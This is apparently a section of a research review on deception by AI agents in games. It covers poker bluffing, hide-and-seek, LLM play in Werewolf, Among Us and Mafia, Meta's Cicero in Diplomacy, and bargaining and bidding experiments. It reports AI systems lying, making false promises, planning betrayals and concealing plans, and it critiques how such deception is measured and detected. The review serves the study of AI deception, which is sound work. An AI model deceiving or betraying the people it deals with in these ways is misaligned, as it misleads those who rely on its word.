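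Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that misleads only by chance. It flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, but the effect on the listener plays no part in the choice. Poker programs also choose at random when to bluff, but their training adjusted the odds according to what bluffs earn, and bluffs earn something only while the cards are hidden. If everybody played with their cards face up, the same training would eliminate bluffs. Shkolnikov therefore treats poker bluffing as a baseline, from before modern language models, for behaviour that responds to the advantage of misleading somebody.

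### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Teams of hiders and seekers moved around a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps, and could push objects or lock them in place. At each time step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The game was therefore zero-sum between the teams and cooperative within each, apart from a penalty of 10 for straying too far from the play area. The hiders began with a preparation phase, in which the seekers could not move and nobody earned rewards.

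OpenAI trained the agents against one another with reinforcement learning and gave no reward for using the objects. Six strategies emerged in turn, each pressuring the other team to adapt.

| Strategy | Team | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Hiders run out of sight and seekers pursue them |
| Building shelters | Hiders | Locked boxes and walls block the seekers' view and their way in |
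| Using ramps | Seekers | A ramp against the shelter lets them climb over the wall |
| Locking ramps | Hiders | Ramps locked at the edge of the arena are useless for climbing into the shelter |
| Box surfing | Seekers | They climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Locking boxes | Hiders | With every box locked, seekers have nothing to ride |

Shelters appeared after about 25 million rounds of play and box surfing after about 380 million. OpenAI had not known that its environment supported some of these strategies.

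None of the six strategies shows an opponent anything false. Running out of sight hides the hiders' position. Building a shelter does too, but it also keeps the seekers out, and the seekers' response suggests that this mattered more. They carry a ramp to the shelter and climb in, as though they know where the hiders are. Locking the ramps and boxes takes away the tools the seekers need to get there, but doesn't affect what they believe about the hiders' position.

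The hiders could instead have built a closed shelter in one corner as a decoy and hidden in another, so that the seekers wasted time breaking in. None of the six strategies involved a decoy. Park and colleagues do report that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, sent forces as a distraction to an area it did not intend to attack. Their evidence is a journalist's account of the game data, which is weaker than the evidence on poker. A feint may also depend on the opponent being inexperienced. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the StarCraft programs as they played them more, perhaps because the training did not guarantee an equilibrium. By contrast, a balanced bluff in poker keeps its value even against an opponent who knows exactly how often the player bluffs.

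The hide-and-seek paper presents its results as evidence of tool use and coordination, and does not claim that the agents deceive each other. Its object permanence test measures how well an agent remembers boxes that have moved out of view, and no test measures whether an agent represents what another agent believes.

Under either definition, hiding is deception only if it gives the seekers a false belief, such as that an occupied area is empty, and not if it merely leaves them ignorant. Hiding might count as deception when a seeker passes a hiding place and searches elsewhere, if it would have stopped had it seen the hider, but the experiment did not examine such cases. The shelters do not count under either definition if the seekers know who is inside. Only broader accounts, such as Bell and Whaley's, count all hiding as deception, and under those accounts even a locked door that blocks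 someone's view could count.

### Misleading without being told to

The poker programs show that optimisation can produce misleading actions without any instruction to mislead. Pluribus started from random play, and Facebook AI, which helped to develop it, says it had no examples or guidance on strategy, so its bluffs can't be an imitation of human players. It also starts a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous one far more often than professionals do, although players traditionally consider this a mistake.

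The result applies to games that reward bluffing, and Brown and Sandholm chose poker knowing it was one. It isn't a reason to expect the same training to produce bluffs when players share a payoff and a false signal hurts them both. Hide-and-seek is further evidence that competition can produce strategies the game's designers didn't foresee, but it isn't a clear case of deception.

Neither game can test false statements. A bet has no literal meaning that could be true or false, and opponents can interpret it only from how the bettor tends to play. Bluffing also breaks no trust, because everyone at a poker table expects it and nobody has promised not to do it. By contrast, when an agent tells a colleague that its tests have passed, the colleague has reason to believe it.

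These programs are also weak evidence about language models, which learn from text full of human bluffs, lies and advice on when to use them. When a language model misleads an opponent, it may have discovered that this helps it win, or it may be following a pattern from its training data or a role in its prompt. Shkolnikov warns against taking such behaviour as proof that a model developed a deceptive strategy independently. Pluribus's bluffs, by contrast, clearly came from the rules of poker and the reward for winning chips.

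## Assigned deception: Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us

Unlike poker programs, players in a hidden-role game talk to one another, so those assigned to deceive can lie in the ordinary sense. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) call such games the canonical testbed for deception by language-model agents.

### One round of Werewolf

The version of Werewolf that Agarwal, Rana and colleagues built for *WOLF* (2025) has two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer who can check one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player each night. Suppose Ana and Ben are the werewolves and Cleo is the seer. At night, Ana and Ben agree to kill Eli. The doctor protects somebody else, and Cleo checks Ben and learns that he is a werewolf. In the morning, the players learn only that Eli is dead.

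Then they debate. Cleo can report what she found, but this reveals that she is the seer, so the werewolves can kill her next. If she does report it, Ben can call her a liar, or claim to be the real seer and say that his check exposed Cleo. The villagers have no private information and must decide whom to believe. After the debate everyone votes, and any player who gets a majority of the votes leaves the game. The villagers' side wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

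If Ben claims to be the seer, researchers have a labelled example of a lie. The game's log shows that the claim is false and that Ben had the information to know it, and the rules give him a reason to lie.

The label is much less reliable for the rest of what Ben says. No one can tell from a log whether he really distrusts Fay, and if he says that Eli died last night, he is telling the truth. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, point out that a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken, so a player's role doesn't determine whether a statement is true. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, nevertheless define everything the deceiving side says as a lie.

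Avalon replaces the killing with sabotage. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest, everyone votes on the proposal, and the team members secretly play cards to pass or fail the quest. A single fail card makes the quest fail, so the players then argue over who played it. In Among Us, impostors kill crew members out of sight while the crew carry out tasks. Players talk in meetings, for instance after somebody finds a body, and each meeting ends with a vote on whom to eject.

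### Skill and inclination

The first studies of language models in these games tested how well the models deceive. One was Hoodwinked, a text game that Aidan O'Gara published in 2023. According to Agarwal and colleagues, its GPT-4 impostors lied convincingly, while the other players were poor at noticing. Ahn and colleagues write that stronger models deceived better in the game because they were more persuasive in discussion. AvalonBench, from the same year, mainly showed that models reasoned poorly over several turns.

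In 2025, Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built an Among Us sandbox and rated models with a "Deception Elo", named after the rating system used in chess. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* reports that reasoning models often excelled at deceiving but were worse at detecting deception. Ahn and colleagues report that experiments in the sandbox also showed researchers can detect deception from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes.

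All of this evidence concerns how well a model deceives when its role requires it. Shi objects that agents told to deceive show only this skill, not their inclination, meaning whether they would deceive without being required to.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* presents its deception as arising from the agents' goals rather than from explicit instruction, but its impostors had the goal of killing the crew and avoiding detection, which they could hardly reach honestly. Agarwal and colleagues' prompts explicitly require werewolves to mislead others. Ahn and colleagues gave half of their impostor set-ups prompts with deceptive tactics and worked examples, and the other half only the rules and the role. The difference in how often the impostors won was not significant. This supports Shi's point, because the role was evidently enough to prompt lying even without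 advice to lie.

A better reply is that skill matters in its own right. The chance that an agent deceives somebody successfully is

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Hidden-role games make a model almost certain to attempt deception, so they measure how skilled it is at deceiving. A model that can't keep up a false identity through a few rounds of questions when its whole task depends on it probably can't do so unasked either. Its limited skill would then limit the harm it could do, even if it were inclined to deceive.

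A low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because the game may not bring out everything the model can do. The model may do badly because its memory or planning tools are poor. Safety training may also have made it reluctant to state falsehoods, even when it is assigned the impostor's role, in which case its score mixes skill with inclination. A high score is good evidence that the model can deceive opponents like the ones it met. To measure inclination itself, an experimenter has to let the model choose whether to deceive, as LieCraft, a 2026 hidden-role game, does by letting players choose their side.

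### Vague answers and false ones

The two largest Among Us studies reached different conclusions about how impostors mislead. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew and impostors. Every meeting had three rounds of statements before the vote. Google's Gemini sorted the statements into falsification (fabrication), concealment (omission) and equivocation, which is vague or noncommittal talk that misleads while remaining technically true. A typical equivocation was admitting to having been near a room but claiming not to have seen much.

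Equivocation made up 91.2 per cent of the statements labelled deceptive, falsification 2.2 per cent and concealment 0.7 per cent, while the rest were missing or unclassifiable. The mix of types did not differ significantly between winning games, where equivocation made up 93.4 per cent, and losing games, where it made up 90.5 per cent. No type predicted who won. The paper suggests that safety training penalises open falsehoods but tolerates or even rewards vagueness.

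The listed categories include none for honest statements, and the results break down deception types for crewmates as well as impostors, so some of the equivocation may be vagueness from players with nothing to hide. In a separate coding of the same games, 98 per cent of all statements were directives, such as a proposal to check a certain room next. Equivocation also rose with the number of ejections, which the paper attributes to social pressure. But an ejection can happen only after a meeting, so games with more ejections also contain more talk to label.

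In August 2026, Ahn and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They built a version of Among Us in the 3D world of Minecraft, where eight agents that process both images and text move around, carry out tasks and meet to talk. Two of the researchers studied 48 game logs and listed 23 deceptive acts, from pretending to do a task to inventing an alibi. A Qwen model then labelled the remaining games. In 576 games with six models as impostors, falsification made up 29 to 51 per cent of deceptive acts, depending on the model, and equivocation made up at most 1 per cent. For every model, more than 90 per cent of spoken deceptive acts were falsification.

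The results may differ because the models did, since Ahn and colleagues' impostors included newer systems such as Gemini-3-flash and Kimi-K2.5. The studies' category boundaries may also contribute. Ahn and colleagues count hedged speech as concealment, but concealment and equivocation together make up no more than 3.4 per cent of any model's acts. The lists of categories probably matter more. Eight of the 12 spoken acts on Ahn and colleagues' list are kinds of falsification, and a vague remark that matches none of the 12 gets no label. In the Llama study, equivocation was almost the only label a vague remark could get. Labelling both sets of transcripts with both schemes would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

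Over 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, impostors won more often when they killed without witnesses (a correlation of 0.43), fled afterwards (0.41) and left the body unreported (0.27). Inventing an alibi had almost no correlation with winning (−0.02). Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception is more decisive than verbal deception. But impostors win by reducing the number of crewmates, so a count of unwitnessed kills partly measures killing rather than deception. Ahn and colleagues concede that some of the acts may just be competent play, and they limit their claims to deception within the game.

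### Deceiving, disclosing and detecting

Whether a lie succeeds depends partly on who hears it, so Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, simplified the game until they could separate the players' contributions. Mini-Mafia has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager decides the game.

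In one game, a detective played by GPT-5 Mini immediately announced that Bob was the mafioso. Bob, also played by GPT-5 Mini, called the claim suspiciously convenient. The villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, but then voted against her.

Costa and Vicente model the mafia's probability of winning, p, with three numbers: the mafioso's skill at deceiving (m), the detective's skill at disclosing the truth (d), and the villager's sensitivity to the gap between those two skills (v).

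ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

If the mafioso's skill, m, exceeds the detective's, d, by 1 and the villager's v is 1, the mafia wins 73 per cent of the time. If v is 0, the villager is guessing and the mafia wins half the time. Costa and Vicente call v detection, but it measures how reliably the villager sides with the more skilful speaker, which isn't quite the ability to spot lies. With v at 2, the same mafioso wins 88 per cent of the time, but if the detective has the 1-point advantage instead, the mafia wins only 12 per cent.

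They ran 14,000 games with ten models, 100 for each of 140 combinations. When they fitted the formula to some combinations and predicted the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting an even chance. The models differed greatly in detection. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small model, was right 85.7 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8 per cent of its games. Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9 per cent of its games. Almost every mafioso answered an accusation with a counter-accusation, so success depended on how well it argued rather than on its choice of tactic. Detectives gained 7.1 percentage points when they spoke last.

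Agarwal and colleagues kept the full eight-player game. After each statement, the speaker privately marks whether it was deceptive and in what way, and the other players rate their suspicion of it from 0 to 1. A player's running suspicion is 0.7 times the newest rating plus 0.3 times the previous value. For example, a player at 0.4 who rates the next statement 0.8 moves to 0.68. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52 per cent in early rounds to 62 per cent by the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed at around 45 per cent.

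The statement labels are less convincing. Werewolves deceived in 31 per cent of their turns according to the abstract, but in 56 of their 74 statements (76 per cent) according to the results by role. Villagers marked 107 of their 150 statements (71 per cent) as deceptive, although they have no secret identity to protect. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers admit to hedging and cautious omissions, so the label covers caution as well as deceit.

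Cleo, the seer, has a better reason than the villagers to withhold information. Everyone hears what she says, so she can't hide a discovery from the werewolves without also hiding it from her own side. If her silence misleads a villager, that is a side effect of her conflict with the werewolves, not a sign that she and the villager want different things.

Labels this common also undermine the main detection result. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, its speaker had also marked it deceptive 71 to 73 per cent of the time. But about 72 per cent of all judgments concerned statements that speakers had marked deceptive, so flagging at random would have done as well. The sample size is also unclear, because the results by role cover 324 statements, which at the reported average of 32.4 per game would come from ten games rather than the stated 100. Agarwal and colleagues also don't name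 the model that played. Given these problems, WOLF's design is more useful than its figures.

Detection can also be tested without live players. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 250 Avalon games. They fixed the quest outcomes in advance, assigned the speaker of each line one of 37 tactics, and had language models write nearly all the dialogue. An investigator who cannot see the roles must name both evil players among four candidates, which a random guess gets right one time in six. In 25 test games, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. After training on the corpus, the small model Qwen3-8B also succeeded in 18, up from 12.

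In 20 games between people, the same trained model named both evil players 35 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before training. These games were harder because they had five candidates instead of four, but the drop from 72 per cent suggests that the model had partly learned how the scripted players talk. The reply to Shi is therefore correct that detection can be measured whatever made the liar lie, but a detector that works on assigned lies may not work on other lies.

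### Models compared with people

In January 2026, Kao and colleagues compared 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. Each game had two mafia members among ten agents or seven to 12 people. GPT-4-Turbo was given the transcripts, with the roles removed, and used to predict who the mafia were. It identified at least one correctly in 52.3 per cent of the GPT-4o games and 58.6 per cent of the human games. The rates expected by chance were about 38 and 40 per cent respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this setting.

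The evidence for this is weak. They report no significance test, and the 198 transcripts are not independent, because some are the same game cut off after different numbers of days. Even if the transcripts were independent, the gap of six percentage points would be smaller than its standard error of about seven. On the fourth day the order reverses and GPT-4o's mafia are easier to spot, but only 17 games lasted that long.

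The two groups also write very differently, with GPT-4o's messages averaging 110 words and people's about six. GPT-4o's innocent players presumably write in the same long, even style as its mafia, which could make the mafia hard to identify even if they have no skill at lying. The judge was a language model from the same company as GPT-4o, and human readers might have found different players suspicious.

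Cui and colleagues examined what such a judge might be detecting, using 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Simple text classifiers distinguished the werewolves' side from the good side with 85.7 per cent accuracy. They also distinguished the good side's special roles, such as the seer, from ordinary villagers with 89.8 per cent accuracy. Since these two groups are on the same side, much of what the classifiers recognise must be how players talk in particular roles rather than signs of lying.

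Comparing only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers removes much of this difference. In that comparison, five language models guessed a speaker's side from a single statement with 60.8 to 70.2 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. The werewolves used slightly more words of both certainty and uncertainty. They also used more words counted as emotional, but this difference came almost entirely from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Human raters, who read whole statements, found that werewolves defended themselves at disproportionate length. None of these measures shows that a particular statement was a lie.

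Cui and colleagues also gave six models the same public conversation and asked each to speak either as a villager or as a werewolf posing as one. The models used more words expressing certainty when prompted as werewolves. This shows that an assigned role changes how a model talks, but the prompts changed both the identity and the speaking goal, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Where the scores disagree

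The studies score deception in different ways, and each score can move for reasons that have little to do with deceiving.

| Score | Where it appears | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Ahn and colleagues; Costa and Vicente | Number of impostors, the opponents' ability, time limits |
| Survival | Earlier studies of Werewolf | Strong teammates, staying inconspicuous |
| The speaker's own label | Agarwal and colleagues | How readily a model calls caution deceptive |
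| A judge's label for each statement or act | *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*; Ahn and colleagues | The list of categories |
| A judge's guess at the roles | Kao and colleagues; Cui and colleagues | Length, style and the vocabulary of each role |

Win rates are the easiest measure to compute, but they depend heavily on the other side. When Ahn and colleagues changed only the crewmates' memory and planning tools, the win rate of GPT-4.1-mini's impostors fell from 60 to 25 per cent. With Qwen3.6-27B, the same change raised it from 44 to 52 per cent. In a pilot, one impostor team won without killing anybody because the game ran out of time. Across the 12 models, those that won more as impostors also tended to win more as crewmates (correlation 0.71), which suggests that general ability at the game explains much of their success.

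Statement labels and win rates can also give conflicting results about how well agents deceive. Llama 3.2's impostors won most of their games, but neither vagueness nor lying predicted which ones. WOLF's werewolves won 70 of 100 games even though the other players' suspicion scores for them rose from round to round, which suggests they were becoming easier to detect. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the wins to suspicion being spread too evenly across the group to produce the right votes.

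Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, reject both win rate and survival as measures of individual play. A player can make bad decisions and still win because of strong teammates, and a werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers while contributing little. They built their test from more than 100 hours of a Werewolf television programme. At decisive moments in a game, a model is given the information that the best player on the winning side had, and it chooses among several courses of action. It scores when its choice matches that player's. About half of the models scored below 0.50, with clear weaknesses in reasoning about deception.

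This removes teammates' effect on the model's score but reintroduces some luck, because the reference player was chosen from the winning side. It also gives no credit to a model that finds a different but equally good lie. Costa and Vicente avoid both problems by testing each mafioso against many combinations of detective and villager, but this works only because Mini-Mafia reduces the game to a single exchange between three players.

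## Broken promises and false claims: Diplomacy, negotiation and bidding

In a mixed-motive setting, unlike in Werewolf, the deceiver wants something that the other party must agree to give, such as military support or a signed contract, and may need it again later. Lying can therefore lose the liar future cooperation. How much the liar loses depends on whether the victim finds out and can do anything about it, which varies a great deal between experiments.

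### What a broken promise costs

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for supply centres. Whoever holds a majority of the centres wins. A unit can support another unit's move, including another player's, and this support can overcome a defender. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

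Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players, as The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* notes, since one player's victory is the others' defeat. But two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, so the relation between two allies is mixed-motive for most of the game.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) measured how much agents gain by breaking promises. Their agents exchange formal contracts instead of words. In one kind of contract, two agents agree not to attack each other next turn. In another, they agree on all their moves. With binding contracts of the second kind, agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. When contracts were not binding, an agent that broke them whenever its simulations favoured another move won two to three times as often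 as agents that always kept theirs.

Kramár and colleagues then let the other agents respond. Some refused to deal with a contract-breaker for the rest of the game. Others imposed sanctions, choosing moves to maximise

V(own) − α × V(contract-breaker),

where V is an estimated chance of winning and α was set at 1. Such an agent gives up one percentage point of its own chances if this costs the contract-breaker more than one. When most players imposed sanctions, habitual contract-breakers won less often than the agents punishing them.

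A more patient contract-breaker did slightly better. Kramár and colleagues tuned it against six sanctioning agents to wait until breaking a contract would gain a lot and the others were too weak to retaliate. The best version won only 1.7 per cent more often than its opponents and kept 99.8 per cent of its contracts. It broke contracts at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53 per cent of the games in which it broke a contract, but betrayal doesn't explain all of these wins, because its opponents were already weak when it broke the contracts.

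An agent that breaks its promises only when the stakes are highest could easily seem honest to a partner, so its average rate of broken promises is a poor guide to its trustworthiness. Punishment also hurts the agents that carry it out. Kramár and colleagues found that sanctioning agents could have an incentive to stop punishing, so the arrangement is only nearly stable.

These experiments show when an agent benefits from breaking promises, but not whether it would do so unprompted, because the researchers programmed some agents to break contracts.

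### How Cicero's messages followed its plans

Meta's Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. An "intent" connects the two. It lists the moves Cicero plans to make and those it predicts or seeks from the player it is addressing. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with that player's help, the language model might write a message asking the player to support the move.

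The language model learned from human games containing 12.9 million messages, many of them presumably lies. If Meta had labelled each message with the moves the player went on to make, the model could have learned to write "I'll support you" when the planned move was an attack. Meta therefore trained a second model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed truthful, and used it to label every message with the moves it implied. A false promise of support got the label "support", so the language model learned to write messages that matched their labels.

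Park and colleagues cite the "truthful" data as evidence of Meta's efforts, but Meta used it only for the labelling model. The language model learned to write from the broader set of human messages, which included lies.

During a game, Cicero worked in four steps:

1. The planner computed a new intent every time Cicero sent or received a message.
2. The language model wrote possible messages based on that intent.
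3. Filters removed messages that contradicted the intent, and messages that would hurt Cicero's chances, for instance by warning a player of an attack.
4. At the end of the turn, Cicero played its latest intent.

Bakhtin and colleagues say that this control made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Cicero still outscored its 82 opponents across 40 anonymous online games, with an average score of 25.8 per cent compared with their 12.4 per cent.

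The design still allowed false beliefs in several ways. One was that messages did not always match Cicero's plan. Experts judged 93 per cent of unfiltered messages consistent with the plan. In a separate test, the filter caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan and removed 24 per cent of all messages. If both tests were representative, about 3 per cent of the remaining messages would still have contradicted the plan.

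The link also covered only the current turn. The intended moves for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year did not depend on the planner's decisions. Although Meta (2022) described Cicero as informing other players of its plans, the filters withheld plans whose disclosure would hurt Cicero. It was therefore built to avoid fabrication about its current move, but also to omit the information its victims most needed.

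### False promises and changed plans

In their survey *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues propose two conditions for an honest commitment. The speaker must mean it when making it and must keep it afterwards. A commitment can therefore meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| | Speaker keeps the promise | Speaker breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker meant it | Honest commitment | Changed plan |
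| Speaker did not mean it | False promise, kept anyway | False promise, broken |

Somebody who sees only the words and the moves can distinguish the columns but not the rows.

Park and colleagues found cases of both kinds in Cicero's transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to protect England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned the betrayal before it offered England protection.

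The order of the messages is good evidence that Cicero did not just change its plan. But the promise was about what Cicero would do if something happened later, and Cicero's planner did not plan later turns. The language model may have written what a human playing France would typically say, without any plan to keep or break the promise. England would have been misled either way. Under Park and colleagues' functional definition, the message counts as deceptive if it belongs to a pattern of false messages that help Cicero win.

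The intentional definition requires that Cicero chose the message for its effect on England. Cicero's filter for harmful messages came close to this, because it predicted how every player would respond to each possible message. But the filter could only reject messages. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that Cicero did not model how its dialogue would affect relationships over the course of a game. It therefore had no estimate of how much trust it would lose by betraying a player.

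In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area demilitarised and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, saying it had expected Russia to betray it first. These look more like changed plans. A changed plan can still lead to deception, because the other player still believes the old promise. If Cicero's filters then block any message that would reveal the new plan, Cicero maintains the other player's false belief, even though the original promise was honest.

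Cicero also told a lie unrelated to any promise. After a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, the kind of thing human players write. An intent lists only moves on the board, so Cicero's plan had no bearing on whether this answer was true.

Park and colleagues do not estimate how often Cicero deceived, and two of their main examples come from a single game. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in 40 games. Most of these messages could have been honest even if Cicero misled its allies when it mattered, so "largely honest" and "repeatedly deceptive" can both be true. Park and colleagues also quote Meta's stronger claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". The North Sea case is the best evidence against that claim, but being sure would require a record of Cicero's intent behind each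 message.

Shi avoided this problem in a set of repeated games by asking each language model for a private plan before its public announcement and final decision. Most of the deception consisted of planned false promises, although asking for a plan may itself encourage planning.

Newer Diplomacy agents lack Cicero's safeguards. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models played best, but a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably complete a match. An ordinary model has no separate planner whose moves control its messages, so whether it keeps its promises depends on its general training and its prompt. Cicero's record is therefore a poor guide to how these models behave.

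### Feigned interest in bargaining

Negotiators can also lie about what they want. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), co-written by Mike Lewis, who later worked on Cicero, trained agents to divide a set of items by talking. The agents sometimes pretended to want items they did not value so they could later concede them.

Suppose a negotiator values a book at 10 points and a hat at nothing, while the other side values both at 5. If the negotiator asks only for the book, the other side may demand something in return. If it asks for both and then reluctantly gives up the hat, it appears to have made a sacrifice. The trick relies on the other side wanting a deal too. It can backfire if the other side finds the opening demand unreasonable and walks away, leaving both sides with nothing.

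Examples from *Evolving Deception* show language models using similar tactics and defending them. Google's Gemini admitted that it had understated its budget, but called this necessary to stop the seller from raising the price. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave misleading information about its alternative offers and described this as "bluffing", a normal part of bargaining. Because these examples were selected, they show that models can recognise such tactics as misleading, but not how often models use them.

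### Who deceives whom in a bidding contest

In the main experiment of *Evolving Deception*, two language models compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder, a junior developer, needs at least $3,500 and 21 days. The other, a senior architect, needs only 10 days but at least $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders write. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that compares each bidder's statements with its true figures.

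Although the bidders compete with each other, the lies the auditor counts are about a bidder's own price, skills and schedule, and are aimed mainly at the client. The deception is therefore mostly between bidder and client, who have a mixed-motive relationship. A rival may lose a contract because of a lie even if the rival is not deceived.

The default prompt instructs bidders to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, and does not mention deception. When each bidder could make only one proposal, the six models tested made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. In debates over several turns, the lowest rate was 80 per cent.

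The set-up makes such high rates less surprising. In the published example, neither bidder can honestly meet all the client's requirements, and the client is prompted to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet them. The session ends when the client chooses, so the junior developer never has to deliver the shop on day 14, and a disappointed client cannot complain, refuse to pay or warn others. The experiment thus removes most of the consequences that lying usually has in a mixed-motive relationship. Its results are more relevant to one-off deals with a trusting client than to repeated business.

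*Evolving Deception* also tested whether bidders would become more deceptive with experience. After a five-round session, a model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy once, without being retrained. When the model had no advice on whether to be honest and its default prompt did not mention deception, the share of sessions with a false claim rose by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share of turns with one rose by 12 to 20 points. Win rates rose much more, from 6 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.

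These improvements are hard to interpret because the starting figures are inconsistent. The figures come from the single-proposal version, in which the client had to choose one of the two bidders, yet the first won at most 10 per cent of default sessions and the second at most 4 per cent. Each session also had only one turn, so the share of turns containing a false claim should equal the share of sessions containing one, but the reported figures for GPT-5 are 64 per cent of turns and 94 per cent of sessions.

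The results also don't establish the paper's claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, because they cover only one revision by one bidder. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, a rare alternative cannot do better.

A smaller test, with three models and ten scenarios, compared different kinds of advice to bidders. All bidders were allowed to lie, even those advised to win honestly. Gemini won every contract after the honest advice, and Kimi won 90 per cent after advice to deceive. But after the honest advice, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral advice. *Evolving Deception* interprets the higher figure as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, yet it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether honest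 bidders can compete.

The same test gives better evidence that the false claims were not just hallucinations. After neutral advice, the models recognised all the deception the auditor had found in their statements, but after advice to deceive, Gemini recognised only 67 per cent of it and Qwen 70 per cent.

### Declarations of attack

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies 20 copies of GPT-5 mini in a game where each agent has industrial and military resources and can attack its neighbours to take their industry. Production and armies can use up a common biosphere, and if it runs out, everybody loses. The agents share an interest in preserving the biosphere but have conflicting interests in almost everything else. The "gaslighting" in the paper's subtitle refers to the researchers falsely leading the agents to believe that they could restore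 the biosphere.

In most versions, agents could declare whom, if anyone, they would attack next turn. Bhandary and colleagues compared each declaration with what the agent then did.

| Declaration | Action next turn | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | Honest peace |
| Attack on agent 1 | Attack on agent 1 | Honest threat |
| Attack on agent 1 | No attack | Bluff |
| Attack on agent 1 | Attack on agent 2 | Diversion |
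| No attack | Attack on agent 1 | Backstab |

They classified the last three as lies. By this measure, 44 per cent of declarations were dishonest when the prompt did not give permission to lie, and 65 per cent when it did. Diversions doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations and bluffs rose from roughly 26 to 30 per cent, while backstabs never exceeded about 2 per cent.

An agent that doesn't do what it declared hasn't always lied. Suppose an agent with five military units sincerely declares an attack on a neighbour with three. The neighbour sees the declaration and builds four more. The attack would now fail, so the agent calls it off, and its declaration counts as a bluff. If another player has already eliminated the target, the agent may attack somebody else, which counts as a diversion. Agents in these runs saw their neighbours' current resources every turn, so they often had good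 reason to change their plans.

The 44 per cent is an upper limit on how many broken declarations were false when made, and the true share could be much lower. A few false declarations may also have escaped notice because the agent ended up doing what it had said. The increase to 65 per cent is better evidence of lying, because agents in both conditions had to cope with changing circumstances. The comparison is imperfect because agents with permission to lie also fought more, with about 345 attacks per game instead of 312 to 321, which gave them more reasons to change plans.

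The rarity of backstabs also does not show that agents usually kept their promises. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents may have feared retaliation, but backstabs could also be rare because agents seldom promised peace. An agent can only backstab after making such a promise, so the relevant figure is the share of peace promises that agents broke. If agents promised peace in 4 per cent of declarations and broke half of those promises, backstabs would make up only 2 per cent of all declarations.

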